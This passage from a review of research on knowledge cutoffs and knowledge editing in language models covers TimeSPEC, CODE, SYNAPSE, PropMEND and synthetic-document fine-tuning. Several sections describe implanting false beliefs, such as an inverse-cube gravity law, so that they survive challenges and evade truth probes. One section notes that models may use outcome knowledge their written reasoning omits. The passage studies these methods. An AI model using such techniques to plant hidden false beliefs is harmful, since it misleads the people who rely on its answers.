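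The same paper introduces TimeSPEC, which filters out later knowledge while the model works. The model searches for pages from before the cutoff and drafts a forecast with an explanation. A checker removes any claim that relies on information from after the cutoff, and the model searches again for evidence to replace it. After a second check, a final step makes the forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

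The table gives Qwen3.5-35B's leakage rate, followed by an accuracy score, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing would score 0.5 on share rankings.

| Method | Forecasting questions | Share rankings | Basketball salaries | US Supreme Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction | 5.2% / 0.805 | 26.0% / 0.704 | 58.5% / 0.635 | 11.7% / 0.815 |
| Instruction and search | 13.1% / 0.854 | 73.3% / 0.724 | 61.7% / 0.889 | 32.5% / 0.835 |
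| TimeSPEC | 1.8% / 0.839 | 12.2% / 0.613 | 12.8% / 0.695 | 5.9% / 0.818 |

Date-limited search increased leakage because some pages carried the wrong date or had changed since. With search, leakage rates were 17% to 19% even on questions about events after the models' training, whose outcomes the models couldn't have memorized. Compared with search alone, TimeSPEC's filtering lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on Qwen's forecasting questions and by less than half a point on those of Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The drop was also small for court cases, where earlier rulings predict outcomes well, but large for salaries and shares.

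The share task is similar to the Tokyo question. The model ranks five companies by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, and the question doesn't mention the pandemic. With only a cutoff instruction, the correlation between its rankings and the real ones was about 0.41. With TimeSPEC, it fell to about 0.23. The paper describes the lower result as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic, but doesn't compare it with forecasts anyone made at the time.

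TimeSPEC blocks later knowledge without removing it, as the paper acknowledges. The final step uses a model trained on text about the outcome, and a list of approved claims can't stop that training from influencing the forecast. The leakage rate doesn't capture this influence because it covers only what the model writes. When Li and colleagues audited written reasoning under a cutoff, about 98% of the explanations contained no reference to later events, yet the models still forecast the earlier questions better than the later ones. Knowledge of the surrounding period may account for some of that advantage, but the models may also have used the outcomes without mentioning them.

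## Can training carry a change through to its consequences?

Editing a model to say that the Tokyo Games took place in 2020 gives it a new answer but no reason for it, and everything else the model has read about the summer of 2021 still supports the old answer. Several recent methods therefore train on longer text that explains why a fact changed and what followed. For Tokyo, this could be a set of news reports in which doctors contain the virus early in 2020, the Games open on schedule and spectators fill the stadiums. These methods are meant to help the model connect the new date with the rest of what it knows, without listing every consequence and writing each one in separately, as ChainEdit does.

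Longer training text also makes success harder to interpret. If the reports mention full stadiums, a model that later describes full stadiums may only have memorised another fact. To show that a change has spread, researchers must ask about consequences that the text left out.

### Models that retract a new fact

A model edited with a bare statement of a new fact sometimes gives the new answer and then contradicts it. For example, after an edit that moved the origin of cricket from England to Australia, Qwen2.5-7B began an answer with "Cricket was created in Australia" but then said that the game was really invented in England. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, published in May 2026, measures how often this happens. It counts only edits for which the model gives the new answer when asked directly. The model then responds to several prompts, some of which offer both the old and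 new answers and also ask for a description of the subject. An edit counts as self-refuting if at least one response states the new fact, then explicitly denies it and doesn't return to it. On Llama 3.1 8B, up to 47% of edits were self-refuting, depending on the editing method.

To test whether faulty editing caused the problem, the researchers made unedited models begin their responses with the new fact, as in "The answer is Australia". Qwen2.5-7B then retracted the statement for 95.6% of the facts. Because this happened without any editing, the researchers concluded that the problem comes from inserting isolated facts, not from the side effects of any particular algorithm.

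This experiment may measure only ordinary disagreement. An unedited model still contains the knowledge that cricket comes from England, and a truthful model should correct a false statement it was forced to make. The paper argues that editors mostly teach shortcuts and leave the old knowledge in place, so a forced answer fairly imitates a perfect edit. But the experiment should have tested how much old knowledge an edit leaves in place. Edited models also retracted their answers less often than the forced model did. In the paper's main tests on Qwen, four of the five standard editors had self-refutation rates between 26% and 45%, although the fifth, WISE, reached 85%.

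The researchers next gave the models a short invented news article explaining each change. For cricket, the explanation was the discovery of documents from the 1790s that described the game in Australia. With the articles in the prompt, the forced model's self-refutation rate fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. But every article also had to state that the new answer was true and the old one was out of date, and the drop may have come from those statements rather than the explanation. Testing an article with the same two statements and no explanation would have separated these possibilities.

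### How CODE trains the explanation into the weights

The same paper introduces CODE (Causal On-policy Distillation for Editing), which aims to get the benefit of the article without keeping it in the prompt. It uses two copies of the model. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and its prompt contains the article N along with the question q. The student sees only the question. Training has two stages:

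1. The teacher writes several lines of reasoning. For each one, z, a program computes the average log-probability that the unedited model, without the article, then gives to the words of the new answer o′:

   r(z) = (1/|o′|) Σ log p(o′ⱼ | q, z, o′₍<ⱼ₎).

   The student trains on the reasoning with the highest score, followed by the new answer.
2. The student writes its own response y. At every word, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's by minimising

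   L = E_y [ Σ_t D_KL( p_teacher(· | q, N, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_student(· | q, y₍<t₎) ) ].

The divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log[P(w)/Q(w)] is zero when the two distributions match. The second stage uses the student's own text because a student that only copies the teacher's responses never learns to continue from its own text, which may already be drifting back to the old fact.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions that combine two, three or four facts from MQuAKE's invented changes. CaKE, a rival editing method, trains on additional multi-hop examples, so the researchers also tested a version of CODE with such examples.

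| Method | Multi-hop accuracy (2 / 3 / 4 facts) | Self-refutation (2 / 3 / 4 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 31.3 / 18.0 / 18.5 | 29.4 / 26.6 / 33.5 |
| CODE | 75.3 / 71.0 / 75.5 | 5.8 / 5.7 / 4.4 |
| CaKE, with multi-hop examples | 87.8 / 80.5 / 87.5 | 28.6 / 45.1 / 32.1 |
| CODE, with multi-hop examples | 77.3 / 74.5 / 83.5 | 2.2 / 1.8 / 3.6 |

The paper's headline figures, 1.8% self-refutation and 83.5% accuracy, are both in the last row but come from questions of different lengths. CaKE led to higher accuracy on this model, but also to far more retracted answers. After 90 simultaneous edits, CaKE had lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 72.0% to 39.4%, while CODE had lowered it only to 71.7%.

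Training without the articles is a better test of their value than the forced answers. On two-fact questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 14.8%, and its self-refutation rate rose from 6.5% to 22.7%. Qwen's accuracy fell less, from 75.3% to 62.0%, but its self-refutation rate rose from 5.8% to 54.4%. The articles clearly help, but they also supply background and reject the old answer, so the comparison still doesn't show how much of the help comes from the cause.

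When asked why a fact had changed, CODE's models gave the article's explanation for 66% to 87% of successful edits with invented changes and for more than 91% with real ones. The models had therefore learned the cause along with the new fact, but the tests didn't check what else the cause would have changed. In one of the paper's examples, the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. A model that carried this change through would also predict fewer tourists at the tower's old site in Paris.

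### Invented events with invented effects

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, from September 2026, does test models on effects. Its benchmark, ParallelEvents, has 41 graphs of connected facts about fictional events between 2030 and 2035, including elections, natural disasters, economic crises and a football World Cup. In one, Typhoon Kael hits Japan with 130-knot winds and causes floods in Okinawa. Language models drafted the events, and annotators corrected about 35% of the entities by hand, for example where two disasters struck the same place at the same time.

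The researchers set the new facts in the future so that they wouldn't contradict what models already know. As a rough measure of such conflicts, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the original object of each fact. For the edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, the count was 120,340. In MQuAKE's invented changes, 38% of these pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles, compared with 0.4% in ParallelEvents. After edits to such well-connected facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. The paper attributes this figure to fine-tuning in one place and to facts supplied in the prompt in another, so the figure is weak evidence about either method.

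ParallelEvents has three kinds of question. Single-hop questions ask for one inserted fact, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Multi-hop questions require a chain of about three facts on average. Causal questions ask about effects that the graph doesn't contain, such as what happens to economic activity after a disaster. An answer to a causal question is correct if it identifies at least one relevant cause and the right trend.

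The paper's training method, SYNAPSE, starts from the list of new facts. GPT-4.1 writes news articles of about 1,000 words on each event and its consequences, and the model trains on these as ordinary text. GPT-4.1 then writes questions, each with a better response y_w, which reasons its way to the new answer, and a worse response y_l, which gives an outdated answer, an invention or an unnecessary refusal. Training on these pairs minimises

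L = −log σ( β log[p(y_w | x) / p₀(y_w | x)] − β log[p(y_l | x) / p₀(y_l | x)] ),

where x is the question, p₀ is the model before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. This raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. About 40% of the event-related pairs concern things the model can't know, and for these the better response is to decline.

The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy after the researchers inserted 542 facts about 29 events.

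| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| MEMIT | 11.0% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| 32 retrieved facts in the prompt | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| All 542 facts in the prompt | 92.9% | 53.5% | 29.3% |
| SYNAPSE | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| SYNAPSE and 10 retrieved facts | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

SYNAPSE's advantage over putting the facts in the prompt comes almost entirely from causal questions. The untrained model with all 542 facts in its prompt did better than SYNAPSE on multi-hop questions, where the answer follows from the facts supplied. On causal questions, models with facts in the prompt declined to answer 44% of the time. SYNAPSE trains models not to refuse unnecessarily, so part of its lead probably comes from answering more often. A model that guesses can get some of these questions right from general knowledge. For example, it could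 guess that Typhoon Kael raised insurance premiums because typhoons usually do.

The test questions cover kinds of consequence that the training questions did not, and only 1.8% of the training questions overlapped with test questions. But the researchers do not report checking the news articles for overlap, and those articles may have described some of the tested effects.

Another experiment shows that a model can learn to spread changes too widely. The researchers inserted 100 changes from the corrected version of MQuAKE into Llama and tested it on new questions, some whose answers should change and some whose answers should not. Before training, the model scored 2% on the questions whose answers should change and 54% on the others. Training only on the changes raised the first score to 76% but lowered the second to 10%. With examples of unchanged facts added to the training, the scores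 were 77% and 52%.

### Thousands of documents about one fact

Fine-tuning on SYNAPSE's generated text and questions without the preference stage did no better than putting facts in the prompt. This is only weak evidence that explanatory text isn't enough, because SYNAPSE used just 210 articles for its 29 events. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 documents for a single fact.

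Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, builds on a pipeline that some of them had published earlier the same year. The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including background and likely implications. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the target model brings up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

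Slocum and colleagues wanted to know how deeply a model holds a fact it has learned this way. Their tests cover three things:

- **Use in other contexts.** One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety in commercial kitchens, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last.
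- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had it criticise a text that assumed the false fact, and debate the fact with another model over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's internal states, then applied them to the new fact and the one it replaced.

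In Llama 3.3 70B, both fine-tuning and a persuasive prompt led the model to use most new facts when answering indirect questions, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. When challenged, the prompted model often gave up the new fact, but the fine-tuned model usually defended it. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B held on to six implanted facts about as often when it was given more room to think critically about them.

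How well a fact took hold depended on its plausibility:

| Kind of fact | Example | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, and even a stricter probe couldn't tell it from real knowledge |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held, and three of five passed the stricter probe |
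| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, but the stricter probe identified it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny |

The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but labeled it false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model put on the false answers to multiple-choice questions. That probability explained around 60% of the variation in most of the later scores.

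They also varied the text while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. The documents ranged from paraphrases of the original description to texts produced from many different writing prompts. More variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved answers about indirect effects. This is the best evidence for training on text that does more than restate the change. But more varied documents will also state more of the consequences, so the improvement may partly come from training on those consequences directly.

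Training a separate model for every change is expensive, and Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, report that it also makes models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. They instead trained one Qwen3-8B model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a marked section of the prompt so that the model would learn to treat whatever appears there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, the share of responses that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On causal questions and rough estimates, it came close to models that were each trained on documents about a single fact, except for events after the training cutoff. It abandoned the facts more easily when users pushed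 back, but it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### Learning facts one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. Some models trained repeatedly on two fixed versions of each statement. Others trained on 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it, applied it in a scenario or contrasted it with common knowledge.

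The researchers graded each answer twice. For example, one question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. A model passed the strict grade only if it answered that the vessel would melt, but it could pass the lenient one by repeating that Zorvathine melts at temperatures below −10°C. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often recite a fact that they couldn't use. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

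After training on all twenty facts, models that had seen repeated statements gave strictly correct answers to 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for models that had seen varied examples. The researchers then taught a model one fact followed by ten more, varying the text for each part separately to find out which part of the training mattered.

| Text for the first fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
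|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Accuracy on the first fact depended on how the model learned the later facts and hardly at all on how it had learned the first one. Repetition may do more harm because it moves the weights further. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for the size of the updates, so they can't rule this out.

Even with varied examples, training weakened some of the model's other abilities. After twenty facts, its average score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy in using new facts supplied in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. CODE's losses were much smaller, but its 90 edits were made together, and neither CODE nor SYNAPSE reports results for a long series of updates.

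The study's results also seem to conflict with CODE's on how to train. Direct fine-tuning on varied examples preserved the earlier facts best, at 46%, while distillation on the student's own responses reached 27% to 31%. In CODE, Qwen scored only 11.0% on two-fact questions after fine-tuning alone. This is probably because CODE's fine-tuning stage uses one selected line of reasoning for each question, which is closer to a repeated statement than to 24 varied examples.

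### Consequences that the training left out

O'Neill and colleagues ran a control to isolate the effect of varied wording. They trained models on 24 differently worded prompts that only asked for the fact or a paraphrase of it. The difference between lenient and strict scores still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. The models had learned to use a fact in new situations without seeing examples of its use.

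CODE's results without multi-hop examples support the same conclusion. Each training question concerned only the changed fact, yet Qwen answered 71% to 76% of multi-hop questions correctly. The test prompts included an instruction to think step by step, so a model could write down the new fact and then recall the next one. It did not have to retrieve both in a single pass, which many of the edited models in earlier studies failed to do.

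Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tried to make changes spread when a model has to answer at once. Like MEND, PropMEND trains a second network, g, to transform the gradient from an ordinary training step, but with the aim of spreading the change to its consequences. For a new fact f, the update has the form

W̃ = W − g(∇L(f)), with L(f) = −log p_W(f).

The second network trains on thousands of facts, each with questions about its consequences. It learns to minimise

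−(c/P) Σ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + D_KL(p_W ‖ p_W̃),

where c is a constant. The first term rewards updates after which the model answers the P questions correctly, and the second penalises changes in its answers to unrelated questions. Once trained, the network needs only the statement of a new fact.

On RippleEdits, this raised a small Llama model's accuracy to 22.4% on questions whose answers weren't in the edited statement, compared with 12.7% for MEMIT. Liu and colleagues then built a cleaner test from invented people and companies linked to well-known things. For example, after learning that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, the model had to name the currency of his country of birth. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, split by whether the second network had trained on the same well-known things and the same relations, such as "currency".

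| Test questions | PropMEND | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar things and relations | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| New things | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| Both new | 17.7% | 51.9% |

Using about seven times as many training examples and a much larger second network raised accuracy on familiar questions to 98.5%, but accuracy stayed at 17.8% when both the relation and the things it connected were new. The untrained model scored 9.1% on those questions, so a little of the skill transfers. The network mostly learned to spread changes along particular relations between particular things, and couldn't do this for arbitrary facts.

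The model already knew the connecting facts here, as the results with the new fact in the prompt confirm. A model can therefore draw consequences from a new fact combined with old ones without being trained on those consequences, but so far mainly when it can write out the steps. The evidence is less clear for uncertain effects, because SYNAPSE's articles and Slocum and colleagues' documents both describe implications. Some effects in *Believe It or Not* were remote. For instance, training on the false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, a model's views shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training text, which suggests that influence fades with distance.

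### Adding a fact and removing one

All of these methods insert a fact or replace one with another. None of the experiments makes a model forget an event and then checks whether it has also forgotten the event's effects. The SYNAPSE paper tests an unlearning algorithm, SimNPO, but uses it to suppress outdated answers and refusals while inserting 150 new facts. Accuracy on the new events was 82.4%, close to SYNAPSE's 85.6%, but the model's score on a hard version of MMLU fell from 44.5% before any training to 14.9%.

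The closest test of removing a fact used the false claim that Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf. The model had been trained on text about his actual move, but fine-tuning changed its answers about the move and related questions to match the false claim. Researchers could do the same with the pandemic by fine-tuning a model on thousands of documents from a world in which the virus never spread. The model might well then date the Tokyo Games to 2020. It should still place the marathon in Sapporo, because it would answer as if the pandemic had never happened but keep its other knowledge of events after 2018. The pandemic is also connected to far more text than one golfer's career, and the claims that resisted fine-tuning were those that contradicted that much of what a model had learned.

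Replacement doesn't erase the old fact either. The standard probes in *Believe It or Not* mostly classified the original facts as false after fine-tuning, but the model trained on the false baking temperature could still mention in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar trace of facts displaced by later training. In cases where a model failed every question about an earlier fact, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. Most of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later, so the newer facts seem to have interfered with the older ones without deleting them.

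Forecasters need a different knowledge cutoff for each question, so a model that treats its prompt as its own knowledge could be more useful to them than one with permanent changes. Sutradhar and Roger's method might be adapted by replacing the false fact in the prompt with a date and training on documents written before that date. But they tested it only with added facts, and a date would require the model to leave out thousands of facts at once.
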